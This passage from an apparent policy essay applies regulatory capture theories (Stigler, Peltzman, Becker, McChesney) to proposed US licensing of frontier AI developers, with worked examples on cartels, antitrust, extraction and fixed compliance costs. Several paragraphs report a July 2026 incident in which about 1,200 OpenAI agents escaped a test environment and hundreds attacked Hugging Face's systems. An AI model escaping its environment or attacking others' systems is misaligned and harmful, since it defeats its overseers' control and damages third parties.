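Stigler first tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits. Farmers owned nearly a million trucks and wanted high ones. Stigler therefore predicted that a state would allow heavier trucks if its farms had more trucks, its railways carried freight over longer distances (where trucks competed less), and more of its roads had good surfaces.

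He ran a regression across the states for each of two kinds of truck, and all three factors worked in the predicted direction. For four-wheel trucks, they explained about half of the variation in weight limits between states, and an extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, they explained a quarter of the variation. Stigler wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but his t-value for road quality in the six-wheel regression was only 1.15, well below the usual standard of about 2.

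The result supports the claim that railways influenced the limits, and that influence is clear in some states' laws. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The regulated industry here was trucking, though, and the railways used the state to restrict a substitute for rail rather than to acquire regulation of their own industry.

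The other test concerned occupational licensing. For each of 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers, Stigler tried to explain the year in which a state first required a licence. He expected licensing to come earlier where the occupation made up more of the workforce, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, and so could organise more easily. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard, although all nine were in the predicted direction. The two factors explained between 1% and 33% of the variation in licensing dates, depending on the occupation. Stigler said that the results were "not robust", and blamed crude data.

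Stigler also compared licensed with unlicensed professions in 1960. The licensed ones earned more, $8,741 a year on average against $5,768, but higher earnings could be an effect of licensing as well as a cause. More interestingly, about 40% of people in the licensed professions worked for an employer, against 88% in the unlicensed ones. Employers have a reason to fight licensing, because they would have to pay licensed staff more, and they are organised well enough to do so. Professions with a national market, such as engineering and college teaching, were unlicensed or only partly licensed, because an employer facing high salaries in one state could recruit in another. Stigler reasonably claimed only "a modicum of additional support" for his theory from these comparisons.

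### Later doubts

The critics in the 2021 collection mostly accept that industries sometimes acquire regulation for their own benefit, but object to Stigler's claim that this happens "as a rule". Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls the claim "a kind of fairy tale". His counterexamples include the 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which car companies strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost over $600 million a year. Sunstein also complains that Stigler did not distinguish laws from the rules that agencies write under them, and never explained what it means to "acquire" either.

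Peltzman, who is far more sympathetic to the theory, agrees that industries often resist new regulation, perhaps in most cases. He thinks the theory better explains what happens afterwards, when the industry has learned to deal with the agency and plays a prominent part in its work. Richard Epstein of New York University adds that popular pressure can overwhelm a well-organised industry on an issue that gets great public attention, and that the industry whittles the law away once the public has moved on.

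Cary Coglianese calls the empirical work in Stigler's article crude. He also points out that within about a decade of its publication, Congress abolished much of the regulation of prices and entry in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications, which a theory of incumbents protecting themselves doesn't readily explain. Andrei Shleifer credits Stigler with founding much of modern political economy, but blames many bad rules on ideology, ignorance or an agency's narrow mission.

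Daniel Carpenter makes the criticism of Stigler that matters most for AI. Stigler recommended inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, so that if incumbents gained, the law was meant to benefit them. Carpenter shows why that inference fails. A perfectly neutral regulator has more data on old firms than on new ones, so it is less uncertain about them and approves their products more readily, and the incumbents gain without having influenced anybody. He and his colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's did.

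### Whom a licence would refuse

Stigler's standard example of entry control was the certificate of convenience and necessity, which a regulator issues only if it thinks the public needs another supplier. When he wrote, US regulators applying that test had not let a new major airline start since 1938. None of the 2026 proposals for AI includes such a test or limits the number of developers. An authority would judge whether each model was too dangerous, and any number could pass.

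A start-up whose models need less than 10^26 operations to train wouldn't have to seek approval, so Erick Erickson misreads the thresholds when he predicts in a Townhall column that, if approval depended on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". An authority could refuse only companies rich enough to train at the frontier, which means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus Meta, xAI and any well-funded newcomer.

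Among those companies, the leaders would have two advantages, neither of which requires anyone to act in bad faith. The first is the record that Carpenter describes. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Commerce Department's testing institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that cooperate on testing. A newcomer would have no such record. The second is influence over the standard, because a company that helps decide what counts as safe affects whether a competitor's model passes.

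However, the leaders reach dangerous capabilities first, and they have had the worst known accidents. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An honest licensing authority would then have had more reason to refuse a licence to OpenAI than to any of its smaller rivals. Licensing would protect the leaders from new competitors only if the authority were more lenient with them than their record deserved.

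### Open-weight models as the substitute

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. For many customers, such a model is the nearest substitute for a closed one, and it limits what closed developers can charge, as margarine limits the price of butter. The Townhall column puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and names Meta, which publishes open models, as the competitor most exposed to licensing. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

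A licence would probably burden open models more than closed ones, even if nobody intended it to. A developer ordered to withdraw a closed model can switch off access, but a developer who has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies. To have a reliable power to withdraw models, an authority would therefore have to stop dangerous open models before release, so for open models a power to block would in practice become a requirement for approval. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also prevent followers from training on a blocked model's outputs, which is one cheap way to catch up.

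The safety case for covering open models is strong, and the four-month gap makes it stronger. If an authority blocked a closed model in January because it could help someone make a biological weapon, and open models stayed on the same schedule, anyone could download the same capability in May. Rules that left out open models would protect the public for about four months. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe and someone trying to suppress a cheap rival would both insist on including open models, so an observer could infer little about motive from that demand. A proponent's response to an exemption for open models well below the frontier would be better evidence, since a safety advocate could accept it without giving up much safety and a monopolist would not want it.

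Amodei's proposed waiting period of up to 90 days could use up about three quarters of a four-month lead if it applied to the leaders but not their followers. This gives an incumbent a commercial reason to want the same delay for everyone. But US law can't bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its models for download. Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only one part of a market, for the same reason that a licence for engineers in one state would fail. To protect American developers from foreign competition, a US licence would need something like a ban on using foreign models or an agreement with other governments.

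### The slowdown as a cartel

A licence wouldn't stop the licensed AI developers from outspending one another on training, just as, in Stigler's example, a trucking licence didn't stop carriers from adding trucks. To raise their profits much, the developers would also need a limit on this competition. This is why critics have paid more attention to Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown than to his proposals for testing.

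Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a problem in game theory. Suppose that each of two developers would save $5 billion by slowing down, and that a developer who races while the other slows takes $8 billion of business from it. If both slow down, each is $5 billion better off than if both race. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Slowing alone would lose it $3 billion, and racing against a rival that slows would gain it $8 billion instead of $5 billion. A promise to slow down is therefore unreliable unless somebody can enforce it. The same problem arises whether the companies want to save money or avoid a disaster.

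The savings would matter a lot to some developers. The Townhall column estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025 and that OpenAI will lose about $14 billion in 2026, while Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel's organiser would want that, but so would anyone who believed, reasonably, that companies will not agree to a slowdown that ruins them.

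US antitrust law, above all the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that this law might prevent the verified pause Anthropic had floated that month. Holland & Knight also expect that a pacing agreement could be characterised as restricting output or slowing innovation, and find that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on October 7 that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

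Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His suspicion follows Stigler's logic, since regulation could keep rivals out and the exemption would let the remaining companies stop competing with each other.

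Other officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But that statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Such agreements may need an exemption, and they are also the form of cooperation that most resembles a cartel. The government added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and aicentral reports that the agencies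 have issued no replacement.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreed slowdown. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose, and that the companies hurt themselves by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have developed common safety protocols and let any delay follow from them. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output, because the catastrophe would destroy so much of it. His argument depends on the estimate of the risk, which is also what people disagree about in the debate over capture.

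Companies that share a standard can also agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a safety standard might do the same unless the agreement left each of them free to exceed it.

A slowdown that Congress imposed by statute would need no antitrust exemption, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. It would also solve the prisoner's dilemma by binding companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei prefers regulation. Stigler would have recognised the advantage, though a statutory slowdown would make a poor cartel in one respect. The companies would still compete to sell their existing models, and prices might fall as the delay let those models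 become more alike. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from lower spending on training. A law that required developers to spend the saved money on safety research would remove much of that gain, so supporting such a clause would be stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than supporting the slowdown alone.

### Public money

The Townhall column accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking a "regulatory moat built and staffed by taxpayers". The part about taxpayers is plausible for OpenAI's blueprint, under which a government office would test models before release. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework put more of the work on evaluators that developers engage themselves. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative, which is evidence against the claim that it wanted taxpayers to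 bear the cost.

Stigler's oil example suggests that free public testing would do little to protect incumbents from new competitors. Anthropic could afford $200 million a year for evaluation, and a newcomer might not, so a government that tested everyone's models at its own expense would help the newcomer more. Public computing power would have the same effect if any qualified developer could use it. A subsidy would favour the incumbents if the government gave it only to companies that already held a licence or had first tested their models.

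### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

The leading developers are few, and each has billions of dollars at stake, so Olson's reasoning implies that they will organise easily. Stigler also conjectured that a more concentrated industry can invest more in its campaign for legislation. Users of AI are numerous and scattered, and each would lose little from licensing. On these points, the theory fits frontier AI better than it fit trucking, which had thousands of carriers.

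But the theory works best when companies in an industry want the same thing, and AI companies don't. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to endorse the slowdown. Clubic reports that he thinks developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. Judging by reported profits and losses, Meta has more money to spend on opposing a rule that hurts it than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Nvidia has its own reason to oppose a slowdown, and PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies have questioned the waiver. Stigler noted that members of licensed occupations less often work for businesses, which have an incentive to oppose licensing. Many buyers of AI models are large businesses, and they have a similar reason to resist a rule that raises the price.

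Unlike oil quotas, AI also has the public's attention. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that the industry was "gambling with our lives", his post drew 165 million views, according to the Townhall column. If Epstein is right about visible issues, public opinion will have more influence than lobbying on whether Congress creates a licence. It will have less influence on the details that decide who gains, such as which earlier model counts as the baseline for a waiting period.

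Stigler's theory does fit the unusual fact that several leading developers are asking for rules. Drug companies, by contrast, fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, although, as Carpenter notes, the established firms stood to benefit from them. But a company may want regulation for a reason other than excluding rivals. AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024) argues that technology companies mostly want to reduce legal uncertainty. Its example is Meta's support for a federal law on children's apps, because one federal law is cheaper to comply with than 50 state ones. That explanation fits OpenAI's blueprint, which combines an override of state law with a test that can't stop a release. It fits Amodei's November principles less well, since they would let states go further in most areas and let an authority halt a company's training.

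## Peltzman's theory: regulators balance companies against voters

American regulators made railways run passenger trains on routes that the companies wanted to abandon. Stigler knew of such cases and treated them as limits on what an industry can get. The legal scholar Richard Posner thought they were a bigger problem for Stigler's theory, according to Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989). Regulation often subsidises particular groups of customers, and an industry in full control would have no reason to allow that.

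Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) put these compromises at the centre of the theory. It treats the regulator as a politician who wants as much support as possible. Producers give support in return for profit, and consumers withdraw it when prices rise. A politician who gives the industry everything it wants loses votes that a small concession to consumers would have kept.

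### The regulator's choice

The regulator's support, M(p, π), depends on the price p and the industry's profit π. Support falls as the price rises, so M_p, the change in support for each extra dollar on the price, is negative. Support grows with profit, so M_π is positive. The regulator can't choose price and profit separately, because profit is a function of price, π = f(p).

Raising the price by a dollar therefore changes support in two ways. It loses votes directly (M_p), and it adds f′(p) dollars of profit, each of which brings in M_π of support. At the best price the two effects cancel out, since otherwise the regulator could gain by moving the price slightly:

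M_p + M_π · f′(p) = 0, or f′(p) = −M_p / M_π

The left side of the second equation is the extra profit from a higher price. The right side, the ratio of support lost to support gained, is positive, so profit must still be rising at the price the regulator picks. At the monopoly price profit has stopped rising, so the regulator always sets a lower price.

At the competitive price the industry earns no excess profit, and a small price increase adds a lot of profit. Peltzman also assumed that the first dollars of profit win the most support. The regulator will therefore usually allow some increase, and the price settles between the competitive and monopoly levels. If voters are angry enough about prices, the price stays at the competitive level.

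Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to supply. Profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). The competitive price is $20, and the monopoly price is $60. Suppose also that the regulator's political support equals profit minus 20 for every dollar the price is above $20. An extra dollar on the price adds 120 − 2p to profit, which equals 20 when p is 50, so the regulator picks $50 to maximise support. If voters care three times as much, so that each extra dollar subtracts 60, the regulator picks $30.

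| Price | Industry profit | Customers' loss compared with a $20 price | Support, voter weight 20 | Support, voter weight 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | $700 | $750 | 500 | **100** |
| $40 | $1,200 | $1,400 | 800 | 0 |
| $50 | $1,500 | $1,950 | **900** | −300 |
| $60 | $1,600 | $2,400 | 800 | −800 |

Customers lose the purchases they give up as well as the extra money they pay. Raising the price from $50 to $60 brings the industry only $100 more but costs customers another $450, so a politician can please customers at little cost to the industry by refusing that last increase.

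### Which industries attract regulation

Peltzman used the same reasoning to predict where politicians will intervene. With a voter weight of 20, a politician in this example gains 900 units of support by starting to regulate a competitive industry and 100 by starting to regulate a monopoly. If the industry already charges $45, regulating it adds only 25. With a weight of 60, regulating the monopoly gains 900 and regulating the competitive industry gains 100. The theory therefore predicts that politicians will regulate industries that are close to competitive, such as trucking, or close to monopoly, such as electricity supply, and mostly leave alone those whose prices are already near the level politicians would set.

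It's hard to say where frontier AI falls on this scale. A model costs billions to train and relatively little to run, so a developer can charge well above the cost of each answer and still lose money overall. The reported losses of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest fierce competition, in which case politicians have most to offer the companies. If Sacks is right that the two have a duopoly, politicians might gain more by restraining them.

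### Becker's contest between pressure groups

Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) shifted attention from the politician to the groups that press for favours. In Becker's model, the outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much influence extra pressure adds, how many people are in each group, and the deadweight cost of the policy. Deadweight cost is a loss to one group that no other group gains. In the table, it is the gap between the customers' loss and the industry's profit, which is $50 at a price of $30 and $800 at a price of $60.

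As a policy's deadweight cost rises, its losers have more reason to oppose it and its winners have less to gain from it. This discourages the most wasteful policies and favours those that correct a market failure. Becker therefore thought that the public interest theory and the capture theory describe results of the same contest between winners and losers.

For AI, this means that even a company interested only in profit has a political reason to care about a licence's safety benefits. In the example, a $50 price costs customers $1,950 and earns the industry $1,500. If the rule behind that price also prevented accidents that would have cost customers $600, their net loss would be $1,350, and they would have less reason to resist it. A licence that excluded harmless competitors would not offset customers' losses in this way, and business customers would have good reason to lobby against it.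 But such opposition can fail. The coalition behind the American scrubber rule got its way even though cheaper methods of reducing sulphur were available.

### Peltzman's own verdicts

The deregulation that Coglianese counts against Stigler was also a problem for Peltzman, who asked whether the theory could explain it in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989). The theory predicts that regulation will end when it no longer produces enough rent to be worth defending, or when political influence shifts.

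Most of the cases fit the theory, by Peltzman's account as Brookings summarises it. Airline regulation was worth about 10% of revenue to the companies and their employees until the late 1960s. The airlines then competed that gain away by flying emptier planes, filling 48% of their seats in the early 1970s compared with 63% in the 1950s, so by 1978 they had little left to defend. Railways, stockbrokers and banks also lost the benefits of regulation before Congress removed it. Peltzman thought the oil price controls of the 1970s forced the industry to share sudden profits, and that the industry accepted this to restore the political balance.

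Trucking didn't fit the theory, because unionised truckers earned a wage premium of more than 30% that was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry. Long-distance telephone service didn't fit either, and Peltzman judged that the public interest theory explained it better. Microwave transmission had made competition practical, which removed the original reason for a regulated monopoly.

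The economists Roger Noll and Michael Levine also disputed some of the successes. They said the railways had lost money for years before deregulation, and that in airlines the gains from regulation were rising when regulation ended. If they were right about airlines, one of the theory's best cases no longer supports it.

Peltzman became less confident in his theory. In the 2021 essay that Lancieri and colleagues published, he wrote that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins and ends. He thinks organised groups tend to defend existing arrangements because they have spent years learning how to deal with them. Federal licensing of frontier models would be a new regulation, so the theory is a poor guide to whether Congress will create it. The theory should be more useful for predicting how an agency would treat the companies once licensing existed.

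### Licensing in Peltzman's terms

A licensing authority doesn't set prices, but it can affect them by deciding how many rivals reach the market. Peltzman's model can be adapted by replacing the price with the strictness of the licence toward entrants and adding public fear of accidents to the support function. Voters then dislike a strict licence because it makes AI more expensive, but like it because it makes them feel safer.

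The earlier numbers can also describe strictness if each level of strictness is measured by the price it leads to. If voters' dislike of high prices has a weight of 60, the regulator picks $30 and the industry earns $700. Now suppose an accident frightens the public, and strictness that raises the price by another dollar wins back 40 units of support by reassuring people. The net weight falls to 20, so the regulator picks $50 and the industry's profit more than doubles to $1,500, even though no company has lobbied harder.

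If fear is stronger still and the reassurance is worth 80, the regulator sets the price at $70, above the monopoly price. Profit falls back to $1,500, and the incumbents would want a looser rule. Sacks's claim that the rules would enrich the leading developers and Trump's claim that they would bankrupt them could therefore both be right, at different levels of public fear.

This version assumes that strictness toward entrants reassures people. In 2026 it probably wouldn't, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Voters frightened by that incident would want duties on the leading developers, and keeping a smaller rival off the market would do little to calm them. The model then needs a second variable, the burden on incumbents, which fear raises directly. A politician would increase that burden until any further increase lost as much support from the companies as it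 gained from voters.

Such a politician would also try to compensate the companies in ways voters are unlikely to notice. Railways, for example, accepted unprofitable passenger services in return for other rules they wanted. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July looks similar. It combined audits and emergency orders, which are easy to explain to voters, with a clause overriding state laws, which is harder to explain. The lighter duties for small developers also fit the model, because start-ups are numerous and a politician can win their support easily. A sincere attempt to write a workable law could equally have produced these features, so they support Peltzman's account of politics without showing capture.

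### After the incidents and the midterms

In Stigler's theory, industries win partly because voters don't know what a rule costs them. But voters now pay more attention to AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, which Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. In Peltzman's model, this attention makes support more sensitive to what the regulator does, so politicians would impose more on the leading developers and give them less in return.

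The poll is weak evidence about licensing, however. It combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a data centre near their home may have no opinion on testing models before release. It also measured how much the issue mattered to voters, not what they wanted done about it.

Politicians' actions after the election fit the prediction better. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would widen the reporting of incidents and remove much of what the industry would have gained from the July version's clause on state law. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt catastrophically risky models. But Trahan's changes have a simpler explanation. Her party will control the House from January, so she needs her Republican co-author less.

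Peltzman's model also has a single regulator, while an American law needs the agreement of several people who depend on different voters. The Democrats' new majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes). Trump's supporters may reward him for blocking a law that most of the electorate would accept. Members of Congress also have interests of their own. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions.

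Public attention may lead to a law, but not necessarily a good one. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, describes the reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 as too complex and far too weak. In May 2009, Senator Dick Durbin said that the banks were still the most powerful lobby in Congress. If AI follows the same course, a frightening incident will get Congress to act, and the companies will have the most influence over the technical rules that come later.

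### Where the translation is weak

Customers see the price they pay every month, but they cannot see the chance of a catastrophe and judge it mainly by recent events. A regulator who follows public support will therefore be too lenient in quiet years and may overreact after an accident, even if the risk has not changed. Enforcement of a statute passed at the height of public fear could become lax a few years later.

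Many of the people whom a licence might protect can't vote in the elections that decide it. A pandemic caused with an AI model's help would kill people in every country, and slower development might mostly benefit people who are now children or not yet born. None of these non-voters appears in M(p, π), so a politician who balanced companies and voters perfectly could still choose a rule much weaker than the public interest requires. Peltzman's theory explains which rules win support and doesn't claim that they are the right ones.

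Many buyers of AI are also voters, which makes their reaction hard to predict. Someone may want a cheap chatbot and also fear what the next model could do. A worker who expects AI to replace them might welcome higher prices. The largest customers are businesses, which have no vote but can organise far better than individual users. The example's single weight on price leaves out these differences, which nobody has measured for AI.

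### Officials who profit from threats

In Peltzman's theory, politicians trade favours with companies and voters. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) that politicians can also gain by threatening a company and then accepting payment to leave it alone. In his account, they can extract a share of either political rents, which regulation creates, or private rents, which companies earn on their own investments. McChesney meant this to supplement theories like Stigler's, not replace them, according to the Independent Institute's review of his later book on the subject.

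McChesney's main example is the used-car warranty rule that Congress ordered the FTC to write in 1975 and vetoed in 1982. Of the 251 legislators who supported the veto and ran for re-election that year, 89% received contributions from the car dealers' association, averaging over $2,300. Of the 125 who voted the other way, 22% received contributions, averaging about $1,000. These figures fit his theory, but they would also fit if the dealers were simply rewarding legislators who already sided with them. To show extraction, he would need evidence that members of Congress ordered the rule expecting payment for removing it.

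McChesney later looked for the cost of threats in share prices. *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* (Sidak, 1998) describes McChesney's study of drug companies during President Clinton's attempt to regulate drug prices. Their shares lost value between Clinton's election and September 1994, when the Democrats dropped the plan for the time being. The shares didn't recover after Republicans won Congress that November, which McChesney took as a sign that the companies had paid to escape regulation. Another explanation is that investors had learned price controls were possible and expected someone to propose them again.

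Gregory Sidak, an economist and lawyer, accepts most of the theory but doubts that companies should give in to officials' threats. Suppose an official threatens a company with a rule that would cost it $10 billion, but would drop the threat for a concession worth $2 billion. Fighting the rule in court would cost $500 million. If there is a 30% chance that the court would uphold the rule, fighting costs $3.5 billion on average, and the company will concede. If the chance is 10%, fighting costs $1.5 billion on average, and the company should sue. Sidak cites the local telephone companies that sued over federal pricing rules in the 1990s and persuaded an appeals court to strike them down.

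The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 resembles extraction in some ways. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

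The government threatened Anthropic with serious losses unless it made a concession, and Anthropic responded as Sidak recommends. But officials wanted a change in the terms on which a customer could use the product, not campaign money, so McChesney's theory covers the case only if political credit counts as payment. The government also carried out its threat, which a successful extortionist rarely has to do. McChesney allows for this, since a politician may accept a loss now to make later threats believable, and other AI developers were watching. His share-price test can't settle the matter, because Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded at the time.

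Nvidia's behaviour after the midterms is a less clear-cut case. Schumer promised that Democrats would investigate Nvidia's leadership, and Lau and colleagues report that the company sought out Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers. It also announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were. The spending on lobbyists is the kind of cost McChesney had in mind, but the verification serves the purpose of the export controls, so a political threat can also extract something the public wants.

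Licensing would give officials a much stronger threat than they have now. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model that would earn $3 billion after release. Its expected profit is $1 billion, but once it has spent the $2 billion, being refused a licence would cost it the full $3 billion. An official who controlled the licence could use that threat to demand things unrelated to safety, such as different terms for military customers. Whether licensing favoured a particular leading developer would then depend partly on its relations with the administration in power. Anthropic's critics expect it to capture the licensing system, but a company in its position could lose from it.

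This gives the companies a defensible reason to want limits on the regulator. One option in Anthropic's June framework would make an agency sue before it could impose a remedy. That could weaken a safety law, but it would also protect a developer from an official with a grudge. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and court review offer some protection too, and by Sidak's reasoning they make an improper threat less valuable. They don't remove the threat, because a developer that won in court on the fortieth day of an emergency order would still have lost forty days of sales.

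## Fixed compliance costs as a barrier to entry

A licence would cost developers money even if officials administered it fairly. Developers would have to write a safety framework, run tests, pay an auditor and answer the regulator's questions, and much of that work is the same for a developer with ten thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Large developers can spread these fixed compliance costs, which don't grow with sales, over more revenue. This is probably the most common reason for expecting licensing to protect them. In an Econlib essay on Altman's 2023 testimony, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro wrote that capital investment already makes entry difficult and that regulatory capture makes it "virtually impossible".

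### Two definitions of a barrier

Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about what a barrier to entry is, and McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion to Joe Bain and George Stigler. Bain (1956) defined a barrier as any advantage that lets established sellers keep their prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. Economies of scale could be one, because if a newcomer has to be large to be efficient, its extra output may push the price too low for entry to be profitable. Stigler (1968) counted only a cost that a firm must bear to enter and that firms already in the industry do not bear.

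Suppose every frontier developer has to spend $50 million a year on compliance. Bain would call this cost a barrier to entry if it helped incumbents keep their prices high. Stigler would not, because every developer pays it, even though he also argued that industries seek regulation to keep rivals out.

A rule that looks equal can still create a barrier to entry under Stigler's test, most obviously if it exempts developers or models already on the market. The test is harder to apply when compliance costs fall as firms gain experience. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* discusses an official California estimate for a different kind of rule, on assessing the risks of processing personal information. Officials estimated that the rule would cost all businesses together $89 million to $354 million in the first year, and 15% to 30% of that in each later year. If frontier rules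 followed that pattern, a developer whose first year cost $50 million would pay $7.5 million to $15 million a year afterwards, so a newcomer would face incumbents with much lower compliance costs. This would still not be a barrier under Stigler's test, because the incumbents also paid for a first year. It would be one if they had learned to comply for free, for example because the government had tested their models at its own expense before the law existed.

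American courts have used both Bain's definition and Stigler's. In 1984 an appeals court treated large capital requirements as a barrier in a case against AT&T, and two years later another relied on Stigler to find no barriers in an insurance market. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, argues that Bain's definition suits antitrust better, because a newcomer's decision to enter depends on its own entry costs, not on what the incumbent once paid. He seems right about prices, but Stigler's definition is better at detecting favouritism.

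### When a costly rule raises profits

Schmalensee illustrates the point with a simple model in which each firm pays a fixed cost to enter and then serves customers at no further cost. The firms sell identical products and choose how much to sell. Assuming that serving customers costs nothing exaggerates the case of frontier AI, where running a model is cheap only compared with training it. If a monopolist would earn $9 billion a year (an invented figure), then n firms would each earn $36 billion divided by (n + 1)² before fixed costs.

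| Firms | Yearly profit of each, before fixed costs | Customers' yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.00 billion | $4.50 billion |
| 2 | $4.00 billion | $8.00 billion |
| 3 | $2.25 billion | $10.13 billion |
| 4 | $1.44 billion | $11.52 billion |
| 5 | $1.00 billion | $12.50 billion |

Suppose each firm's total costs, including training, are $1.4 billion a year. Four firms can each cover that with $40 million to spare, but a fifth would lose $400 million. A rule that costs every firm $50 million then drives one of the four out. The remaining three each make a profit of $800 million, twenty times as much as before, even after paying the same $50 million.

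If the other fixed costs had been $1.2 billion, all four firms would have stayed and the rule would have cost each $50 million. A cost of this size reduces the number of firms only when the weakest is already close to leaving the market. If those other costs were equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 billion and $1.44 billion, the range in which the market supports exactly four firms, the rule would remove one of them about 11% of the time.

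*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) proves that a firm can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs in a wide range of models of markets with few sellers. This can hold even if the firm's own costs rise more than its rivals', and even if it is less efficient than the firm it drives out. In the example, a survivor could accept up to $810 million a year in new costs if that got rid of the fourth firm. The paper warns regulators that companies may appear to argue against their own interests "not because they are public spirited" but because the rule will leave them with fewer competitors. This is one answer to Trump's question about why an industry would ask for costly regulation.

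The result holds only if the firm asking for the rule is confident of surviving the added cost. That is doubtful for Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have lobbied most visibly for rules. Their largest rivals, Google and Meta, can pay for AI out of other businesses, so a general rise in fixed costs could threaten Anthropic and OpenAI first.

Rules can also raise costs that do grow with sales, such as a duty to screen every conversation for help with weapons. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a dominant firm facing many small competitors. They pointed out that a firm raising its rivals' costs needn't sell at a loss, as it would in a price war, and gains even if the rivals stay in business. The dominant firm profits if the rule lifts the price it can charge by more than it lifts its own average cost. At unchanged sales, the price rises by

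ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) · ε_s))

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of serving one more customer, σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers and the small rivals respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, a 1% price rise loses 1% of total demand, and the same rise makes the rivals supply 2% more. A rule that costs rivals $9 per customer then lets the dominant firm charge $4 more, so it gains if its own cost rises by less than $4. If it has 90% of the market, the figure falls to $1.50. Burdening tiny rivals is hardly worth the trouble, which is another reason why an offer to exempt start-ups says little about a leading developer's motives.

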